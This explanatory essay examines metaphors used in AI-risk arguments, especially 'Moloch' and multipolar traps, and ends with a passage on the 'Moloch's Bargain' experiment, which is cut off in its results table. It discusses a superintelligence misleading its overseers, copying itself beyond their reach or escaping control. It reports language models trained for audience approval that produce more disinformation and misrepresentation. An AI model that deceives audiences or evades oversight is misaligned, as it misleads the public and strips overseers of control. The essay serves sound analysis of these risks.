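# Metaphors and analogies used to describe the risk from superintelligent AI

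## What metaphors and analogies do in an argument

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. People who argue about whether such a system would be dangerous have no past case to point to, so they compare it with things they know: gods, demons, genies, nuclear weapons, foreign nations, corporations. Some call the competition to build it an arms race, others a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects), and others Moloch, after a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children.

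Some of these comparisons are metaphors, which describe one thing in words normally used for another. Others are analogical arguments, which infer that something is true of AI because it is true of something that resembles AI. The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can serve as either.

### The argument without the comparisons

Most of the comparisons attach to a single argument, and it is possible to state that argument without any of them. It takes for granted that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence. It then runs roughly as follows:

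Premise 1: A very capable AI system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend.

Premise 2: Companies and governments are competing to build such systems, and the competition may shorten the time they spend checking them.

Premise 3: If a system is more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to correct its mistakes.

Conclusion: There is some chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence and never regain it.

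In Premise 1, a system has a "goal" if its actions keep tending towards the same outcome when circumstances change, whether or not it wants or feels anything. Alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

Both premises have critics. Few people deny that AI systems sometimes do things their makers did not intend. The dispute over Premise 1 is about whether a superintelligence's errors would add up to a stable goal at odds with what people want or stay scattered and local, and how far training on human writing gives a system human-like values as well as knowledge. The competition described in Premise 2 is clear, but a company that ships a harmful product loses customers and faces lawsuits, and a government can require the same checks of everyone at once. How much checking is lost to competition is an empirical question.

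The argument probably depends most on premise 3. Defenders of that premise argue that a system able to out-think its overseers could also mislead them, or copy itself beyond their reach. Critics answer that being better at intellectual work does not by itself give anyone control of money, factories or soldiers, and that weaker systems would make the first serious mistakes while people could still correct them. Some researchers also dispute the starting assumption, because they doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence at all. A person could also accept every step of the argument and still think the chance of harm is small.

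### Naming, illustrating and inferring

Calling the competition between AI companies "Moloch" names Premise 2, perhaps memorably, but gives no reason to believe it. The story of a genie granting a badly worded wish illustrates Premise 1 by helping a listener picture an unintended goal, without changing how likely the premise is. By contrast, a comparison serves as evidence when somebody argues that states have kept nuclear weapons in check through treaties and inspections, and could therefore do the same with AI. That conclusion has no support without the nuclear comparison, and the argument fails if the two cases differ in a relevant way.

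In practice these uses overlap. Gentner (2025) points out in *Analogy* that an analogy invites people to project inferences from the familiar case onto the new one. A speaker who only meant to illustrate a point cannot be sure that the audience won't draw such inferences. A metaphor used as a name can also shape how people think. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas uses "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so embedded in policy that people may no longer notice it is one. One of his examples is "cyberspace". For over a decade the US military treated the internet as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, which expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and helped bring about US Cyber Command.

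Analogies have misled scientists too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes nineteenth-century physicists who thought atoms were something like tuning forks and searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the patterns of a vibrating body. The analogy guided their research for many years, but quantum mechanics later explained the lines in an entirely different way.

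### Source, target and mapping

Every comparison has a target, the thing to be explained, and a source, the familiar thing used to explain it. The mapping lists which feature of the source stands for which feature of the target. Much of the modern study of metaphor goes back to *Metaphors We Live By* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980), which argued that metaphor shapes thought and action as well as language. Its leading example is argument as war. People attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections, and they actually win or lose. An arguer intent on attack, however, overlooks the cooperative side of arguing, such as the time the opponent is giving up in an effort at mutual understanding.

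No mapping is complete. People spend time as they spend money, but there are no time banks, and nobody gets back an afternoon spent on a failed project. In an afterword to the 2003 edition, Lakoff and Johnson say that a mapping can also add features to the target. Many people live without asking whether they use their time efficiently, and the comparison with money makes time a resource that can be wasted. Added features are a particular worry with superintelligence, because nobody can inspect the target to check whether they are there.

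In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of the same name, in which people making an analogy discard the attributes of the objects and try to keep the relations between them. For example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Whether their shapes are similar or different doesn't affect the analogy.

People also favour relations that are connected to one another, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle. When they compare the atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter, because mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and orbit, in which a change in one alters the others. Gentner calls a match of attributes alone "mere appearance" and says it explains little. A chatbot's resemblance to a butler is roughly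 this kind of match if it rests only on good manners. Good manners don't show whether the chatbot does what its employer wants, which is a relation.

### When an analogical argument is sound

Gentner's theory describes what people are likely to infer from an analogy, but those inferences may be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more systematically than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, so by the systematicity principle the analogy gives better support for life on Mars today. But cold makes life less likely, and ancient Mars was probably more hospitable. To judge the analogy, one needs to know how each matching feature affects the conclusion, which a count of matches doesn't show.

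In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three further conditions for an analogical argument. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the target. Finally, the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists, for instance, had long modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. The analogy failed Hesse's third condition once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

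The encyclopedia entry calls all of her conditions too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy about things with no observable properties. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, without knowing of any causal link between it and the other twelve, and he rightly asked for an experiment. Which differences are essential also depends on what one is trying to conclude.

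Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps only what is sound in Hesse's and sets two requirements for an analogy. First, the source must have a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the further feature one wants to infer, which Bartha calls prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it, which he calls potential for generalization. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Judging this analogy means finding what the proof for rectangles relies on and asking whether any of it is known to fail in three dimensions. Listing the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles does not help.

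Even an argument from analogy that passes scrutiny may establish little. Darwin thought the similarity between selection by breeders and natural selection made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", enough to make it worth testing against the facts. No one has found an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference, so each argument has to be judged in light of its own subject matter.

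### Four questions for any comparison

Put together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask of anyone who compares AI with something else:

1. What maps to what?
2. Do the source and the target share the causal mechanism?
3. Where does the likeness end, and does the conclusion depend on that part?
4. Does the literal restatement still go through? In other words, if one writes out the same argument without the comparison, does the conclusion still follow?

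The slogan "AI is the new electricity" makes a convenient trial. A plausible mapping looks like this:

| Electricity | AI | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One supply runs lamps, motors and telephones | One model translates, drafts and writes code | Yes |
| Owners redesigned factories to make use of it | Firms reorganise work to make use of it | Probably |
| Current follows fixed physical laws | A system may pursue a goal by new routes | No |
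| A breaker cuts the supply and the danger ends | Operators switch a system off | Disputed (Premise 3) |

Someone might conclude from the slogan comparing AI to electricity that AI will spread through most industries and change the value of labour relative to capital. The Institute for Law & AI review includes both among the slogan's implications. Electricity spread because it was a cheap input to nearly every kind of production, and AI could well spread for the same reason. The comparison fails for goals and the routes to them, but the conclusion doesn't depend on either. Stated literally, the argument is that cheap inputs with many uses tend to spread widely and that AI is becoming one. This supports the conclusion, although it doesn't establish how fast AI will spread, and someone would still have to check the costs.

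Someone might argue that safety codes and cut-off switches will control the dangers of AI, as they did those of electricity. They worked for electricity because its hazards stay the same from one building to the next, so engineers could learn them from accidents, and because current does not look for a way around a breaker. If Premises 1 and 3 are true, a superintelligence differs from electricity in these respects. The literal restatement therefore needs an extra premise, that AI's hazards will be as fixed as electricity's, which is what the two sides were already arguing about. The analogy's failure removes one reason for thinking AI safe, but it does not show that AI is dangerous.

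The fourth question only requires the arguer to do without the particular source under test, so one can give up electricity, or genies, and still talk about goals. If Lakoff and Johnson are right that people cannot avoid thinking metaphorically, a fully literal restatement may be impossible. Even "pursuing a goal" evokes somebody chasing something. Maas also counts "agent" and "optimization process" among the frames for AI. People who think of an agent ask about its incentives, while people who think of an optimization process may distrust their human intuitions about how it will behave.

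### Maas's review of 55 analogies

Maas sorts the 55 analogies in his review into five groups. They concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a god or demon), how it works (an agent, an evolutionary process, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave, a child of the mind), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity), and its side effects (from pollution to existential risk). He also lists what each analogy draws policymakers' attention to. For nuclear weapons, he lists geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. For gods and demons, he lists only a force beyond human understanding or control, which gives policymakers little guidance.

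He argues that comparisons shape policy at five stages:

- **Innovation.** By one account, calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers behind it after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
- **Research on impacts.** Scholars' choice of terms affects which disciplines take up a technology and what methods they bring. The likeness between software code and legal text, for example, drew in lawyers.
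- **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigners who dwelt on gruesome injuries helped to win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but have had less success against "killer robots".
- **Policymaking.** Officials who think of an AI system as a product will reach for product-safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development. (Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which calling crime a beast or a virus shifted people's preferred remedies somewhat.)
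- **Legislation and the courts.** Section 230, a US law, shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot that judges liken to a search engine might enjoy some of that protection, and one they treat as a content provider would not.

Studies of AI metaphors have multiplied since, though mostly on other subjects. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview from November 2025, covers work on classrooms, newspapers and radiology, but found no academic analysis of the metaphors in AI safety, such as "guardrails". It does quote a quip by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, about a headline in which the head of an AI company warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe wondered whether it would be better to take a different path, which is a fair question about the metaphor's mapping.

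Maas thinks an analogy cannot be wrong, only more tenuous or less suited to a particular purpose or set of values. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes his view in much the same way. His view seems correct for analogies used as names or illustrations. It also fits the electricity comparison, which supports a conclusion about industry but not one about safety.

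Judging an analogy by how well it serves its purpose is too lenient when the analogy supports an inference. Maas describes lawsuits in which the plaintiffs call AI image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Others reply that the models store no such copies, and compare them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If the models do not in fact store copies, an infringement argument that rests on those copies fails, however well the comparison suits the plaintiffs' purpose. Maas comes close to granting this when he warns that careless analogies can attribute to a technology characteristics it does not have.

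The Institute for Law & AI review offers regulators a checklist that covers which features a metaphor emphasizes, whether it captures them well, what it leaves out and what other metaphor could have been chosen. These questions address the mapping and its limits, but not directly whether the two cases share a causal mechanism or whether the argument holds without the comparison. An official choosing a word for a statute can perhaps skip those last two questions, but anyone who uses a comparison to conclude that people will, or will not, keep control of a superintelligence needs to answer them.

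## Moloch as a name for competition that nobody wants

In Leviticus, God forbids the Israelites to give their children to Molech, and in 2 Kings, King Josiah defiles the place near Jerusalem where parents had burned their sons and daughters as offerings to Molech. Scholars still argue over whether the word originally named a god or a kind of sacrifice. In the second part of "Howl" (1956), the poet Allen Ginsberg made Moloch a monster of modern America, with windows for eyes, armies for fingers and money for blood, and blamed it for destroying the minds of his generation.

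People who argue about AI mostly know the name from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Many readers of Ginsberg take Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of it, but he uses the name more broadly for any situation that everyone involved dislikes but nobody involved can end.

### Why personify something that isn't a person

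Alexander retells a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a parody of a religious text. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that, if it's what they want to do. He protests that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she tells him that they should stop.

To explain why they can't, Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Everyone hates the arrangement, including the leaders, but each citizen obeys and enforces the rules because they expect the others to do the same. They would all be safe if they stopped at the same moment, but the others would kill anyone who stopped first.

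Alexander likes the image of the demon, though he doesn't believe in it, because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". Giving such a system a name and a face prompts people to ask who is behind it, and when they look, they find only people reacting to one another.

In a point-by-point reply to the essay, Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, doubts that the country would last. He expects that somebody would say over dinner that the rules are nonsense. Relatives would not kill one another for agreeing, so the idea would spread from family to friends until nobody enforced the rules. He is probably right about this example, because no citizen gains from the shocks, and people would want to stop once they knew that enough others would. But talking isn't enough in the example Alexander relies on most, because each person gains by breaking the agreement.

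### The fish farms

That example comes from Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). Alexander wrote the FAQ about five years before he reposted it, and by then it no longer fully reflected his views. He was arguing against people who are certain, before looking at a case, that a free market will handle it better than a government.

A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. A farm's waste fouls the water and costs every farm, including the polluter, $1 a month. A filter removes all of a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms pollute, each polluter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

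| Farms that pollute | Profit of a polluter | Profit of a farm with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $0 | (none) |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| None | (none) | $700 |

An owner who disconnects a filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to the farm's own waste, for a gain of $299. This gain is the same whatever the other owners do, so each owner does best by polluting. But the other 999 farms lose $1 each, so every disconnected filter lowers the farms' combined income by $700 a month. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than they would if everyone filtered.

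The owners see this and sign a pact to use filters. One owner, Mike, stays out and earns $999 while the signatories earn $699. Others notice, and the pact collapses. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who pollutes.

The king only needs to threaten polluters with a fine of slightly more than $299 a month. With a $300 fine, a lone polluter keeps $699, a dollar less than the $700 the same owner would earn by filtering like everyone else. Polluting always gains an owner the same $299, so the fine works however many others are polluting. If the owners believe the king will collect the fine, none of them will pollute, and he won't have to collect it.

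The result depends on how many farms there are. If only three shared the lake, and universal pollution still wiped out each farm's $1,000, each polluter would cost every farm, including its own, about $333. A $300 filter would cost less than that, so all three owners would run one without a pact or a king. The companies training the most capable AI systems are closer in number to three than to a thousand. How strongly the trap applies to them therefore depends on how much of the damage from its own carelessness each company expects to bear, which can't be worked out from the fish farm example.

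The Slate Star Codex FAQ cites the collapse of the cod fishery off eastern Canada as real-world evidence. No fishing company wanted to catch less, because its competitors would have taken the fish instead, and Alexander thinks strict government quotas could have saved the stock. Canada did set quotas for years before it closed the fishery in 1992, but it set them too high, partly because government scientists had overestimated the number of fish and partly because ministers were reluctant to put coastal towns out of work. The King of the Lake has an easier task, because he knows exactly how much damage each polluter does and nobody lobbies him.

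### The general form of the trap

Alexander lists fourteen examples, including sweatshops, arms races, cancer, scientific publishing and the US Congress, and draws from them a pattern called a multipolar trap. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance get ahead, and the rest copy them or drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead any longer, and everyone is worse off for having lost what they gave up. Then another chance arises and the process repeats.

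Competition can eliminate a value even if nobody who holds it changes their mind. In one of Scott Alexander's examples, rats colonise an island and multiply until food runs short. One sect abandons art to spend more time scrounging, and fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually the artistic rats die out, without ever having decided to stop making art. The same could happen to cautious AI companies. Persuading every current executive to be careful would achieve little if careful companies then lost their customers and investors to careless ones.

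Some of the fourteen examples are less extreme. In education and science, as he describes them, competition lets people carry on at a fairly high level but keeps them from fixing obvious waste. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own gets fewer exciting results than her rivals, so she waits for everyone else to change. One reader replied that scientists could start by praising colleagues who are slightly stricter than average, which takes no central coordination and little effort.

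Competition that nobody wants can be described without mentioning Moloch, and that plain description is hard to dispute. People can still disagree about how common such competition is and whether AI development is an example of it.

### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

Alexander gives four reasons why most people don't live like the last of those rats, and he thinks technology is weakening all of them.

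Physical limits are the first restraint on this competition. A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them, so cruelty is profitable only up to a point. Stimulants and tracking devices could extend that limit, and a robot that needs neither food nor sleep would remove it. Human populations also grow slowly because each birth requires a pregnancy, whereas a digital worker could copy itself almost instantly.

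Alexander compares humanity's spare resources to a dead whale on the sea floor. The animals that find the whale live well until others arrive and breed enough to finish it. He thinks humanity's surplus leaves room for art and philosophy for now. Digital minds that copied themselves freely would use up that surplus.

Competitors also have to satisfy the people they depend on. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee get too bad, or Americans won't buy it, and it can't let wages fall too far, or the workers will leave. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs the workers, and competition no longer protects them. Politicians similarly have to please voters to win, but better propaganda would let them win votes while doing less for voters.

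That leaves coordination, which for Alexander includes laws, professional codes, friendships, schools and religions, since all of them set rules and punish those who break them. Technology helps people to organise, but it has also given them ways of trading that no authority can trace or stop. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would by definition hold more than half of all power, which would make any coordination against it useless.

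Alexander concludes that the traps get very bad as technology advances without limit. The four restraints do look vulnerable, but the historical record is mixed. Artir points out on Nintil that a burst of innovation ended the oldest trap on the list. Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew until they reached the limit of their food supply. Rich countries are now so far from that limit that their birth rates have fallen below two children per woman. Artir also notes that people can give up slavery because they think it wrong, even where it is still profitable, a possibility that Alexander's scheme barely accounts for.

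### Two endings and a gardener

Alexander thinks this can end badly in two ways. The first he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about AI. Somebody builds a superintelligence that pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and it destroys everything else in the process. The second comes from the economist Robin Hanson. People emulate human minds on computers, the emulations copy and edit themselves, and competition among them strips away whatever doesn't help them compete. Art and love go early. Consciousness might go last, leaving a busy economy with nobody in it to enjoy the results. (Hanson doesn't regard his scenario as a nightmare, and Alexander thinks he is wrong about that.)

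"The opposite of a trap is a garden," Alexander writes, and a garden needs a gardener. The King of the Lake is one. An ordinary government is another, but it still has to compete with other countries. If it bans dangerous research, it must eventually copy the countries that don't, or spend more and more on keeping them out. Nick Land, a philosopher whom Alexander answers in the essay, would have people submit to the competition. Alexander instead wants a gardener so powerful that it has no rivals.

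He thinks a superintelligence could fill the role. Machines that design better machines might improve so fast that one gets far ahead of every competitor and can suppress competition permanently. If that machine shared human values, people could keep what they would otherwise lose to competition.

Before this, Alexander speaks favorably of monarchy, suggesting that a king alone faces no competitive pressure because he has already won. Several readers objected that real monarchs compete all the time, since they need generals, officials and a court to carry out their orders, and any of these might replace them. On Nintil, Artir adds that kings also compete with other kings, so the argument would only work for a monarch of the whole world. Alexander concedes this last point in his remarks about walls and foreigners. Neither objection applies to his gardener, which would have no rivals and might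 not need generals. But nothing would then restrain it if its values were wrong, and Alexander admits that perfect coordination under one ruler risks producing a Stalin.

A more awkward problem is that the remedy for racing gives each developer another motive to race. It requires somebody to build a superintelligence with the right values before anyone else builds one. Alexander himself says that humanity would be "super-doomed" if several such machines took off at once, and anyone who believed this would have a strong reason to build theirs first.

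The metaphor also makes the argument more persuasive. Alexander brought in Moloch to show that nobody is in charge, but by the end he writes that the present rulers of the universe want people dead and that only another god can kill Moloch. Lakoff and Johnson point out that a mapping can add features to its target, and this one has added an enemy with a will, which was absent from the fish farm example. A stronger god then sounds like the obvious answer. The literal problem is that many parties face bad incentives. A fine, a contract or a treaty might change those incentives, and a single ruler of everything would be needed only if all of these failed.

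### Escaping without a king

On Nintil, Artir mainly objects that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish and treat each encounter as if it were the only one. He thinks lowering the selfishness from 100 per cent to 95 would be almost enough to avoid the destructive competition Alexander describes. Few people would betray their family in a prisoner's dilemma, and he cites a study by Khadjavi and Lange as evidence that even actual prisoners often cooperate. Most dealings in life also repeat, so a person who cheats has to face the same people again.

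Suppose the fish farm owners face the same choice every month, and all of them filter until somebody cheats, after which they all pollute for ever. A cheat earns $999 in the first month and nothing afterwards, while an owner who keeps filtering earns $700 every month. Let *d* be what a dollar next month is worth to the owner today, allowing for any chance that next month never comes. Filtering is worth 700 / (1 − *d*) in total, which exceeds 999 when *d* is above roughly 0.3. Nearly any business values next month's money more than that, so on these assumptions the owners would keep filtering without a king.

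With a thousand farms, though, the threat isn't very credible. One cheat costs each neighbour $1 a month, which most would never notice. Those who did notice would each have to give up $700 a month to punish the cheat.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how real communities handle this problem. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where for centuries nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for the fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. A fisher entitled to a good spot that morning would soon notice anybody else using it. Ostrom found that commons which lasted for generations tended to have clear membership, rules that the users had helped to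 write, and easy ways for users to monitor one another. They also usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily. Such penalties are far more believable than a threat to ruin the whole lake over one filter.

Her work is probably the best evidence against Alexander's claim that nobody within such a system can fix it. But these communities did use force at times. A reader of the Nintil post cited Port Lameron Harbour in Nova Scotia, where fishers claim a territory eleven miles along the coast and more than thirteen miles out to sea, and defend it against outsiders. The reader calls this coercion, which seems right.

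Some industries have also restrained themselves. Artir mentions makers of television tubes who formed a cartel to shrink production in an orderly way as demand fell. He also mentions PayPal's merger with its rival X.com in 2000, when both companies were more worried about a financial crash than about each other. He cites research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution, though he acknowledges some evidence of one in employment protection. Cartels are an awkward example because most countries ban many of them to keep companies competing. AI companies that agreed to slow down might have to persuade a regulator that the agreement was legal.

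Artir proposes that the fish farm owners sign a contract that binds nobody until all thousand have signed it. Mike can no longer earn $999 by staying out, because if he refuses to sign, the contract lapses and everyone earns nothing. If he signs and then cheats, a court fines him until he complies. Mike could still refuse to sign unless the others bribe him. If each of them paid him *P* dollars, he would earn 700 + 999*P* and they would each earn 700 − *P*. The lake's total profit would be $700,000 with or without the bribe. Artir leaves the courts to decide whether Mike has any right to pollute, and therefore whether he has any claim to the bribe.

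So Artir needs an enforcer too, and he and Alexander disagree less than the tone of either piece suggests. They differ on how powerful the enforcer has to be. Two AI companies in the same country could sign such a contract and sue each other over it, but a company in the United States and one in China have no court above them that could fine both.

Like Alanya's fishers, AI developers are few and watch each other closely. But much of what matters in AI development happens inside private data centres, where rivals can't easily see it. Inspections might change that, though nobody has shown that they would.

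### When there may be no next round

The best defence of Alexander is that the arguments in the previous section all assume that the competitors will meet again. A fishing community that gets its rules wrong has a poor season, and its members can debate the rules before the next one. If the first superintelligence gives its owner an unassailable lead, or escapes everyone's control, nobody will have a later chance to punish whoever rushed. As a rough guide, in the fish-farm model even an owner who cares about future profits as much as present ones does better by cheating once the chance of another month falls below about 30 per cent.

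This defence is stronger for the end of the race than for the years leading up to it. AI companies release new systems every few months, and each release is a round in which the others can see who tested properly and respond. Uncertainty about which round is the last usually helps cooperation, because nobody knows when cheating has become safe, but only as long as the end seems distant. When several companies start to believe that the decisive system is a year away, they all have less reason, at the same time, to behave well for the sake of later rounds.

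The communities Ostrom studied also had time to correct their mistakes. Many of their rules developed over generations, and people adjusted them after seeing them fail. Users of a technology that changes completely in a few years have little chance to do the same.

Artir argues on Nintil that people are mostly safe from Moloch until emulated minds start competing or someone builds a superintelligence badly. That was easier to say around the end of 2015, when he wrote it. He accepts that both problems are unsolved and doesn't claim to have an answer, so his confidence about lakes and cartels is very little guide to what happens once they arrive.

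### Two mechanisms under one name

Another difficulty is that Alexander uses "Moloch" for both the multipolar trap and proxy optimisation. Proxy optimisation means pushing so hard on a measurable stand-in for a goal that improving the stand-in no longer advances the goal.

His coffee growers are the clearest case. Suppose they discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers ill, and the customers don't know. Sales used to be a reasonable measure of whether growers gave customers what they wanted, but now a grower can raise sales while harming customers. Competition makes the pesticide more tempting, but a grower with no competitors could profit from it too.

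The fish-farm story, by contrast, involves no proxy. The owners want money, their accounts measure money, and they all know the outcome in advance. A single superintelligence with the wrong goal could also turn everything into paper clips without competing with anybody, though Alexander calls such a machine "the ultimate trap".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The king's fine works because he can see who has a filter. A fine would do nothing about a pesticide that nobody has detected. The remedy there is to test the coffee and stop treating sales as proof that customers are well served. Better measurement does not help the fish farmers, because they already know how dirty the lake is.

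Applied to AI, the multipolar trap belongs to Premise 2 of the basic argument, that competition may shorten the time developers spend checking their systems. Proxy optimisation is one explanation for Premise 1, that a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. A treaty that ended the race would give researchers more time, but they could still train a system on the wrong measure. Two companies could also go on racing each other even if their systems did exactly as they were told. The two processes reinforce each other, since a company in a hurry is likely to optimise harder for whatever it can measure. El and Zou's "Moloch's Bargain" explores this connection in an experiment with language models that compete for an audience.

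Artir makes a related complaint on Nintil and sorts the essay's examples by cause. Some, like the prisoner's dilemma, come from bad incentives. Others come from ignorance. In a dollar auction, for instance, people end up paying far more than a dollar for a dollar bill because they don't see where the rules lead, and one bystander can stop it by explaining the game. Artir attributes Las Vegas, which Alexander also blames on Moloch, mostly to human biology. He then divides all the problems into those somebody knows how to solve and those nobody does, and accuses Alexander of listing many solvable ones before moving on to superintelligence as if it were another problem of the same kind.

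Alexander could answer that the small cases establish a mechanism and that technology only makes it stronger. This works for the race between developers, which has the same structure as the lake example if the payoffs are similar, but not for the paper clip example. The collapse of a cod fishery shows that competitors can wreck something they all depend on, but it isn't evidence about whether engineers can give a machine the goals they intended.

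### The name in AI advocacy, and the question of blame

Campaigners on AI risk have adopted the name. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, used it in 2023 while arguing for a pause in training the largest AI systems. In the institute's podcast episode *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*, the former professional poker player Liv Boeree discusses how to resist Moloch and whether new institutions could help. The episode also covers beauty filters, scientific citations and the acceleration of AI. The institute returned to the subject on 29 September 2026 with *Visualizing Moloch*, an episode with Tom Cozens about a short film on the AI race.

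The Moloch metaphor is appealing because an everyday example makes it easy to understand. A person who retouches their photographs looks better than those who don't, until everybody does it and nobody gains. AI companies can easily be seen as being in the same position, but that comparison needs to be argued for, because the cases differ. People who use beauty filters can stop next year if they get tired of them, and they don't set the rules of the market, whereas a large AI company can lobby for rules or against them.

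Calling competition Moloch may excuse people too easily. One reader of Alexander's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, credits it with showing that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one". Alexander encourages this reading when he writes that Moloch sets business practices and that "no one else has any choice in the matter". That is a reasonable description of a clothing manufacturer who would go bankrupt within months if he raised wages. It is less convincing for someone who founds an AI company knowing that another competitor will speed up the race, or for an executive at a company with plenty of cash who shortens a safety test to launch before a rival.

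Discussing sweatshops on Nintil, Artir offers a way to tell these cases apart. He suggests that some owners simply don't care much about their workers. If so, factory conditions reflect the owners' preferences rather than a failure of coordination. The same distinction applies to AI. A developer who is really trapped would welcome a rule that slowed all competitors equally, as a fish farmer who wanted clean water would vote for the $300 fine. If a developer says competition leaves no choice but lobbies against any rule that would bind everyone, it does not want to get out of the trap. This test isn't perfect, because a company might honestly think a rule is badly drafted or that foreign rivals would ignore it, but it would then be fair to ask which rule the company does support.

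It still makes sense to talk about the system, because replacing one reckless executive achieves little if the next one faces the same pressures, and people who feel accused tend to stop listening. But blame also helps keep competition in check. Alexander makes this point in his account of coordination, where students who shun cheats are enforcing a rule, just as a school does when it expels them. If "Moloch made us do it" became an acceptable excuse among AI developers, their colleagues would have one less way to discourage recklessness.

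## The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment on language models

In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University published *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper named after Alexander's demon. They trained language models to please an audience and found that most of them also became more deceptive. They describe this as trading alignment for competitive success, and they expect markets to have the same effect on companies' models.

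### How the training worked

El and Zou had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to write text that would win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the source.

The audience was 20 film characters, all played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who loves her dog, and a washed-up actor who hates his old catchphrase. The model under study wrote two versions of the same text, each character chose one, and the majority decided the winner. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an account of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the small simulated audience a significant limitation.

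El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing text and trains the model to write more like the winning text. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the characters thought of the two versions, which may teach it why one won.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained version for the same audience, while another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, checked the texts for harm. Its tests were fairly narrow. A speech or post counted as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the source. One post said a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. A pitch counted as misrepresentation if it seemed likely to breach American consumer law, as when a trained model called a watch case silicone although the listing never mentioned silicone. gpt-4o also checked for encouragement of unsafe behaviour and for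 populist phrases such as "take back". Counting these phrases as a harm is debatable, since many candidates use them sincerely.

### Gains and harms from the same training run

| Task and model | Training | Contests won against untrained model | Harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winners only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation, 2.28% to 2.41% (+5.7%) |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation, 2.28% to 2.60% (+14.0%) |
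| Sales, Qwen | Winners only | 50.1% | Misrepresentation, 0.91% to 1.43% (+57.1%) |
| Elections, Qwen | Winners only | 52.4% | Disinformation, 5.70% to 6.97% (+22.3%) |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation, 5.08% to 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation, 1.66% to 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation, 7.78% to 5.53% (−28.9%) |

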